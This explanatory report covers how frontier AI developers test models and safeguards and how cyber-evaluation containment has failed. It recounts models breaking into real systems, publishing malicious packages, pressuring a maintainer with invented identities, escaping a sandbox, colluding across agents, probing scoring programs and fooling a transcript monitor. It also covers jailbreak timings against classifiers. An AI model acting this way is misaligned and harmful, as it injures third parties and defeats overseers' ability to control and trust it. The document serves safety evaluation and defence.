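One of those tests covered practical laboratory knowledge that people normally gain only by doing the work. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80% when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct answers, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, only slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97%, while Pro scored 39.26%.

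Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. The company was already treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, with the safeguards that this rating requires, and had decided beforehand that only a 30% jump on the biochemistry problems would call for further investigation. But relying on a stand-in is safest when its score is far from any threshold that matters. If the experts' score had been the threshold for those safeguards, relying on GPT-5.5's result would have left Pro without them.

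OpenAI skipped a set of professional hacking challenges when testing Pro because GPT-5.5 had already scored too close to the maximum for the test to show further improvement. Testers would have needed harder challenges to find out whether Pro was better at hacking.

The amount of computing also matters when users can buy more of it than testers had. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt at a narrow hacking task, and up to 100 million per attempt at a simulated attack on a whole network. Performance was still rising at those limits, so a score at a fixed budget does not show the most the model can do. A report should state the budget, and a planner should compare it with what a determined attacker could afford.

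### Specialised versions

Someone could often make a more capable version of a model than the one a company releases. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should also fine-tune and test a version for each dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. Otherwise, they underestimate how capable someone could make the model. Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and he could not confirm from public reports that it was keeping the commitment.

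A commenter who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 was surprised that such fine-tuning was still not standard almost three years later. The commenter warned colleagues at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The colleagues agreed to add it eventually and used weaker methods in the meantime.

Another commenter replied that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people later fine-tune the model for particular tasks and build new scaffolds, and no tester can try all of these in advance. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* similarly warns that no small team can find everything internet users will find after release, so companies need to set their thresholds accordingly.

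Adler accepted that this is generally true, but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. The exchange suggests that a developer can test the specialised versions that exist and create one for each of the most serious risks, but needs a buffer for later improvements that nobody can foresee.

This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) are public, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune them. A company that keeps the weights private and controls fine-tuning can limit who makes specialised versions, but it still has to account for better prompts and scaffolds.

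### Calculating a safety buffer

Suppose a developer believes that a model would become dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours (an invented threshold). Testers measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The developer will not run another full test for six months.

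The developer first needs a growth rate. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, six months contain one and a half doublings:

growth in six months = 2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

alert threshold = 40 hours ÷ 2.8 ≈ 14 hours

If a model's time horizon is below 14 hours today and grows at the assumed rate, it should still be below 40 hours at the next test.

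This assumes that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Suppose that users with more time, better scaffolds and some fine-tuning could complete tasks 1.5 times as long. A measured horizon of 14 hours would then correspond to a real one of about 21 hours, and the alert threshold has to come down:

alert threshold = 40 hours ÷ (2.8 × 1.5) ≈ 9.4 hours

How much a test should allow for better elicitation depends on the field. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, so tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than it does.

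The result is sensitive to the other assumptions too:

| Time until the next full test | Doubling time | Alert threshold | With a 1.5-fold elicitation shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 23.8 hours | 15.9 hours |
| 6 months | 4 months | 14.1 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 8 months | 4 months | 10.0 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 10.0 hours | 6.7 hours |

A two-month delay to the next test therefore lowers the threshold as much as cutting the doubling time from four months to three. A three-month doubling time is plausible, and a cautious developer would plan for it. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though it later made a correction that lowered the values for some recent models.

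The time in the formula should run until the developer can act on the next result. If a full test takes a month and putting new safeguards in place takes two more, a developer that tests every six months needs a buffer that covers nine months.

METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In this example, testers could measure whether a model had reached an alert threshold of 9.4 or 14 hours. They could not reliably measure whether the release version was below the danger level of 40 hours, so they would still need a buffer even if they tested that version. If they measured a horizon of 20 hours, they would know that the model had passed the alert threshold, but not how much of the buffer was left.

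The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation because it is an average across many models and tasks, while the developer needs to know how one model will improve at one dangerous task. A single training run can produce a sudden jump, as happened with the maths scores of some open models. The calculation gives the highest threshold that is defensible under the stated assumptions, so a developer who doubts them should set a lower threshold or test sooner.

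### Deciding which tests to repeat

The planner can use the following procedure when a release version differs from the one that testers examined.

1. Identify both versions. Record the exact checkpoint, instructions, tools, scaffold, computing limits and safeguards for the tested system and for the one that users will get. Check the record against what actually ran, because a product name may not be enough. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

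2. List every change since the test. Ask the engineers responsible for training, tools and product settings separately, since none of them may know about all the changes. Include any specialised version that the company has made or plans to offer.

3. Decide whether each change needs a full repeat, a short comparison test or neither. The planner should write down the reason, especially for a decision not to test.

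For the third step, Google DeepMind requires a new full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and that improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check, staff compare the versions' size, origin and scores on general benchmarks after each post-training run. They may also run light versions of the early warning tests. General benchmarks could miss an improvement in a narrow field, so a version fine-tuned for hacking, for example, needs a hacking test even if its general scores have not changed.

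The table below gives a starting point for other cases.

| Change since the test | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A large new training run | All capability and behaviour tests in full |
| Fine-tuning for a particular field | All tests in that field in full; a short comparison elsewhere |
| A new tool | In full, any test in which the tool could help the model do harm |
| A new scaffold | A short comparison on the same tasks; full tests if the results differ |
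| More computing effort per answer | A short comparison on the hardest tasks; full tests where the old score was near a threshold |
| Minor training to improve formatting or instruction-following | A short comparison that includes tasks the model failed for those reasons |
| New safeguards | The safeguard tests in full |
| A change to the product's appearance | Nothing, provided that the model receives the same input |

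In a short comparison test, testers give both versions the same tasks under the same conditions and score them by the same method. OpenAI did something similar when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking as coding agents. It took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions, had both models continue from the same points, and used an automated monitor to classify what they did. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, although nearly all the problems were minor. Both models showed serious misbehaviour, at the second-highest of the monitor's severity levels, at a rate of 0.01%.

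The scoring method has to stay the same because changing it can create a difference in results by itself. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Before comparing the versions, the testers should decide how large a difference they can accept and make sure they have enough tasks to detect it. Gringras calculated that with 500 tasks for each version and a starting score of 90%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 percentage points. With fewer tasks, the testers could miss a drop of that size and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. To claim that two versions are equivalent, they need the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within the accepted margin.

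For a dangerous ability, the testers should also compare the new score with the alert threshold. In the invented example, suppose the checkpoint had a time horizon of 8 hours, below the threshold of 9.4, but the release version reaches 11. The developer then needs to run the full assessment before launch.

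## Testing safeguards that are unfinished or switched off

If a model can do something dangerous, its developer needs to test it once with its safeguards switched off and again with them running. The first test shows how much harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards, and the second shows how hard it is to get past them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Testing without safeguards shows whether this rule applies to a model, and testing with them helps to show whether the company has met it.

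Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish the results of safety tests run both before and after mitigations are added. Attackers have several ways round a model's safeguards. People keep inventing jailbreaks, customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's own service can sometimes train its refusals away, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any filters.

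Switching safeguards off can be difficult. Engineers can disconnect a classifier, but safety training changes the model itself. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they may have to make a version without refusals for the test. OpenAI disabled its biological content filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but in one test the model's frequent refusals still limited SecureBio's analysis.

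Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking scored unusually low on a test of practical laboratory knowledge because it refused or deliberately limited its answers to 30% of the questions. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts such responses as correct. This may overstate the model's knowledge, but it keeps refusals from hiding a dangerous ability.

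### Four combinations of ability and safeguards

FAR.AI's paper describes four possible outcomes and what a developer could do in each case.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | Release is probably safe, perhaps even with public weights |
| Low | Weak | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
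| High | Strong | Release through a controlled service may be safe if the developer protects the weights and restricts fine-tuning |
| High | Weak | The developer should not release the model until the safeguards improve |

Testing a model only without safeguards can reveal a dangerous ability, but not whether a controlled release would contain it. If a developer tests only with safeguards on, the model may refuse everything, and the developer won't learn what would happen if someone got past the refusals. The developer might then publish the weights of a dangerous model because it behaved well in tests.

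One objection is that a safety case needs only one good argument. If a model cannot cause serious harm even without safeguards, a developer can release it without showing that it refuses dangerous requests. FAR.AI's researchers reply that the developer will need working safeguards for later models and should find out early whether they work. That is a reason to plan ahead, but it does not weaken the argument for releasing the present model. The objection applies only to models that are clearly below the dangerous level, however. OpenAI could not rule out High cybersecurity capability for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it had to rely on safeguards.

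Safeguard strength is also a matter of degree. In December 2025, AISI reported that safeguards had improved but testers could still bypass them in every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A useful safeguard test therefore measures how much skill and time an attack takes, as well as whether it succeeds.

### What developers disclosed

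In early 2025, FAR.AI's researchers compared what leading developers had published about their models.

| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for "low-refusal" versions | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | Unclear | Unclear |
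| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often those versions still refused. Meta published one sentence about chemical, biological and similar risks, and did not specify which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", although they still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

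These findings describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and access has since improved in at least some cases. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one version representing the launch model and another that refused fewer requests.

FAR.AI's researchers also tried both measurements on four models. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but o1 complied with less than 15% of those requests and GPT-4o with 50%. A test of ability alone would have made the two look equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and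 Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but scored only 55% and 45% on the chemistry questions.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* uses illustrative limits of 60% for chemistry accuracy and 20% for compliance. Under those limits, GPT-4o had high ability and weak safeguards. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would count as having low ability. The compliance figures are also imprecise. A rate of 15% is about six of 39 requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 30%, which includes the 20% limit. The test measured whether models complied with dangerous requests, and a developer would need separate red-teaming to learn how well the models' refusals withstand an attack.

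### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested its hacking ability and its safeguards. The model solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, given five attempts at each. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The network had no active defences. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, so the release depended on its safeguards.

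OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second AI model, which could block dangerous answers. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which produced prohibited content even in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI stopped AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

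AISI's work supports some claims about GPT-5.5 but leaves others open.

| Claim | Does AISI's test support it? |
|---|---|
| Skilled attackers could break the original safeguards within hours | Yes |
| The original safeguards failed on every malicious query that OpenAI supplied | Yes |
| The launch safeguards block AISI's jailbreak | Unknown, because AISI could not verify the final configuration |
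| Finding a new jailbreak for the launch version would take longer than six hours | Unknown, for the same reason |
| The launch safeguards are as weak as the original ones | Unknown, because OpenAI had changed them |

OpenAI relied on its external red-teaming to assess the final safeguards. In those tests, the launch configuration, which AISI did not have, blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. OpenAI also reported that later configurations resisted earlier attacks better, but it did not say whether it had tried AISI's jailbreak again. Blocking known attacks is also easier than withstanding new ones.

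### Safeguards that changed during testing

OpenAI had also tested unfinished safeguards before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the Safety Reasoner, an AI model that blocks dangerous prompts and responses. They used checkpoints ranging from GPT-5.2 Thinking in December to GPT-5.2-Codex in January, not the model OpenAI was about to release. During the testing, OpenAI changed the Reasoner's configuration several times and updated the policy that defined what it should block.

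The red-teamers spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks. They found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. In the remaining 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the Reasoner should have blocked but did not. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks didn't need to delay the release, because it had other safeguards and would fix the gaps over time. The 132 missed cases gave OpenAI a test set for later versions.

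OpenAI expected that a newer Codex model might change some of these results, but probably not significantly. That is plausible for how well the Reasoner recognises dangerous prompts, which does not depend on the model that answers them. It is less certain for how well the Reasoner recognises dangerous answers, because a more capable model may write dangerous material unlike anything in the earlier tests.

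OpenAI also concluded that bypassing the Reasoner took a lot of effort. The red-teamers needed about 229 hours on average for each complete universal jailbreak. But OpenAI noticed that skilled groups worked faster, and AISI needed only about 10 hours to develop one against a model protected by the Reasoner. To estimate how long its safeguards will hold, a developer should look at the fastest skilled team, because an average also includes groups that found nothing.

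AISI's jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of the test queries when it had up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of just 0.75% would produce this result:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 0.78

A safeguard could therefore block more than 99% of attempts and still fail against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI relied partly on account monitoring to catch such people. Repeated attempts from one account are easier to notice than a single attempt, but OpenAI acknowledged that banned users might return under new identities.

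### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also started a dispute about misalignment safeguards, which are meant to guard against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model, its first with High cybersecurity capability, without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group saw this as a possible violation of SB 53. The California law took effect in January 2026 and requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

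OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework requires these safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release and could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy.

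OpenAI's system card confirms some of the facts behind the complaint but does not establish a violation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on tests of related abilities instead. It monitored staff use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use. Whether the framework required more depends on the disputed wording.

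Even under OpenAI's interpretation, its decision to omit the safeguards relied on a weak capability test. A developer needs the same quality of evidence whether it uses a low score to justify omitting a safeguard or to claim that a model is safe.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. By August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber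 Threshold* (2026).

### How to test and retest safeguards

The following procedure keeps each result tied to the safeguards that produced it.

1. Freeze the configuration. Before the test, an engineer records the versions of the model, classifiers and monitors, along with their thresholds and the policy they enforce. The record should also specify the product and the type of account. OpenAI gives verified security professionals fewer restrictions, for example, so a test on an ordinary account does not cover theirs. If someone has to change the configuration during the test, the team gives it a new version number and keeps the results separate.

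2. Confirm that the safeguards are active. Testers send known inputs that each safeguard should block and harmless ones that it should allow, then check the logs to see which safeguard acted. If the model refuses a request, its refusal may hide the fact that a classifier is disconnected. Testers should therefore also send the classifier a prepared dangerous answer directly. They should repeat the check at the end of the test and on the public product at launch. OpenAI did not explain the configuration problem that affected AISI, so outsiders cannot tell whether this check would have caught it.

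3. Test the safeguards separately and together. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, expert attackers got past the model's own refusals, but a classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. Testing only the model would have understated the protection, and testing only the whole system would have hidden the failed refusals. Testers should record how long each successful attack took to develop and how many attempts it needed. They should also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24.1% of the answers that GPT-5.3-Codex's Safety Reasoner flagged were ones it should have flagged.

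4. Test again after each fix. The team gives the new configuration its own version number and repeats the check from step 2. It then replays the successful attack with variations, along with earlier attacks and harmless requests, because a fix for one problem can create another. The people who found the flaw should also have time to look for a way round the fix.

The number of replays matters when an attack works only occasionally. If an attack still succeeds in 0.75% of attempts after a fix, a tester who replays it 20 times has an 86% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would need about 400 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

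Full retesting can take too long when attackers are already using a jailbreak on a public product. In that case, the developer should release the fix after a short check that uses known inputs, the original attack, and a sample of harmless requests. It should keep the old version ready in case the fix causes problems, and set a date for completing the full test. Until that test is complete, it should not claim that the new safeguards have passed. If the flaw could lead to severe harm, the developer can restrict access to the affected feature while testing continues.

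A short check is easiest to defend when a fix only adds a block. A replacement classifier may miss attacks that the old one caught, so testers should replay all known attacks before it goes live.

A developer has less reason to skip the full retest before launch, because it can still postpone the release. OpenAI could have corrected the configuration problem and given AISI more time with GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A delay would have had drawbacks, including for security professionals who wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI instead relied on its other red-teaming and disclosed that AISI had not verified the final configuration. A developer that makes the same choice should also state whether it replayed the outside team's attack on the launch version, and what happened.

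## Checking the test environment before a run

Capability testers often switch off a model's safeguards and rely on the test environment to keep the model from harming anyone. If the environment does not work as its builders describe, the model may attack people or companies outside the test, and its score may no longer measure the task the testers meant to set.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common hacking test, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Mistakes in the setup can lead to real harm or a misleading score. A model with unintended internet access might break into a real company or look up a solution. If the machine has no flag on it, the model might spend hours attacking it and score below its real ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations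 (records of what the models wrote and did) and found several cases of successful cheating on coding and hacking benchmarks.

### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six of them, which made up three incidents. The earliest dated from April.

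In the most serious incident, the fictional company in an exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real website and broke into it. It took login details and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

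The fault went unnoticed because both companies assumed the environment was closed, and neither tested every route to the internet before the runs or watched the logs as the models worked. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

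Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. If reviewers had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)^6 ≈ 0.04

They would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. A connection test before the runs would have been far quicker, but it would have had to cover more than the obvious route. Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access, while Mythos 5 got online with login details it found inside the exercise. A tester who only tried to open an outside website could have concluded that Mythos 5's environment was closed.

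The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has largely conceded the point, acknowledging that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, in its security work in the spring.

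The July review also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had skipped. One transcript in that set recorded a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. The first break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, not three. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work, and found no further cases of similar severity.

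Irregular's environments also affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had reached the internet from a test that should have been isolated, and that one model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. A mistake by one testing company can damage the results of every developer that uses it.

### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

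In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real. It carried on each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the machine it had entered was unconnected to the exercise.

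Anthropic warned against concluding from these incidents that newer models behave better, although the research model, which stopped its attack, was the newest of the three. The incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and saw different clues, so nobody can tell from three incidents how much of the difference came from the models themselves. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the research model's run, the model continued its attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

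In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. In further replays, stronger evidence of a real target made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet was real, but did not significantly change its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet.

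These findings make the false prompt a weaker excuse, but it still makes the models' behaviour harder to interpret. A model that attacks a real company after its developer has promised that everything is simulated may be reckless, misled or both. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the target as simulated. In their simulated tests, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

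The runs are less useful as capability tests. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to set up the accounts it needed to publish the package, and the research model searched elsewhere because it could not reach its target. Failing under these conditions does not show that a model was unable to solve the exercise as designed. The break-ins set a weak lower bound on the models' hacking ability, because the models used only basic techniques.

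### AISI's runs with intended internet access

In July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access during a hacking test so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

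AISI had allowed internet access in these runs, so no model had to escape from anything. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains why models broke the rules, since they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

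On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The environment worked as AISI intended, but AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not review that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

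Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had placed no network limits on the models. AISI had isolated the models from its own systems, and none of the models tried to break through that barrier, but people on the public internet had no equivalent protection.

Open access also let separate runs affect one another. One model left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later models found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, and success in a later run might have depended on help from an earlier one.

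### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 report on the incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

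The incident put outsiders at risk and could also have made the evaluation's score unreliable. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that an agent entered one outside system because that system held information related to the benchmark. A model that learns how the scoring program works can get a high score without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

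A check of the network settings could have found the open connections in Irregular's environments. It would probably not have prevented OpenAI's incident, because nobody knew about the flaw. Testers need a second barrier that holds if the first fails, and monitoring that can stop a run in progress, to protect against unknown flaws.

### Conditions for resuming tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. By 31 August it had resumed internal and external evaluations under the conditions set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The conditions apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too.

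By default, a cyber evaluation must now run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation and should also have the model under test look for ways out, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision. Ideally, this search happens inside a second sandbox without internet access.

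Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved, because models often look for other ways to complete it when a target is offline. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and it must phrase limits as instructions rather than as facts about the environment. If the network is misconfigured, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction.

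Instructions cannot replace isolation. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a rule stated only in the opening prompt might have had little effect by the end.

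Anthropic also requires live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Its own new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring the reasoning alone would not be enough. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

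OpenAI made similar changes while it was developing Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It set out these requirements on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Work that runs untrusted code needs stronger isolation, and a single breach must not give a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. Automated monitors must cover all use of Astra with tools. A significant number of training and evaluation tasks were still on hold then, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

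OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models needed, although the figure varied widely between tasks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for up to an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was publicly available. An automatic block is safer for irreversible actions.

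Despite the new requirements, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training in September, through the DNS fault described earlier.

Outside investigators may still find causes the companies missed. METR has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from a longer period. AISI also planned a review with METR. METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of models hacking third parties. OpenAI said in August that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations safely. Neither METR's findings on Anthropic nor Irregular's paper appears to have come out by the end of October 2026.

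### The cost in realism

Cutting off internet access makes a hacking test less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and look up documentation. AISI had allowed open access for this reason. It now requires staff to justify any internet access and is building finer network controls. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has decided to run future evaluations without the internet.

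Testers can make an offline environment more realistic by adding copies of common tools and documentation. They will not anticipate everything a model might need, so they should publish what was missing alongside the result. Those gaps make a low score weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the model online.

A behaviour test loses realism if its prompt forbids every harmful action, because it then measures whether the model obeys explicit rules rather than whether it shows restraint without them. Measuring unprompted restraint requires a simulation in which the model can do no real harm. Anthropic built one based on the Mythos 5 incident. In that simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

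The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real situations. But simulations allow fairer comparisons, because testers can give every model the same starting point. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

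Some uncertainty of this kind is better than testing on people who never agreed to take part. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### A readiness check

The team should complete this check for each environment before the first run, and again whenever someone changes the environment or a more capable model is about to use it.

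| Check | What the team does | Do not start if |
|---|---|---|
| Network paths | Tries every route out from inside the environment, including proxies, shared services, login details in the exercise files and links to other runs; then has the model look for more under supervision | Any route leads to a system that the test plan does not list |
| Instructions | Compares every statement in the prompt with the measured set-up, and solves the task once by the intended route | A statement is false, or the target is unreachable |
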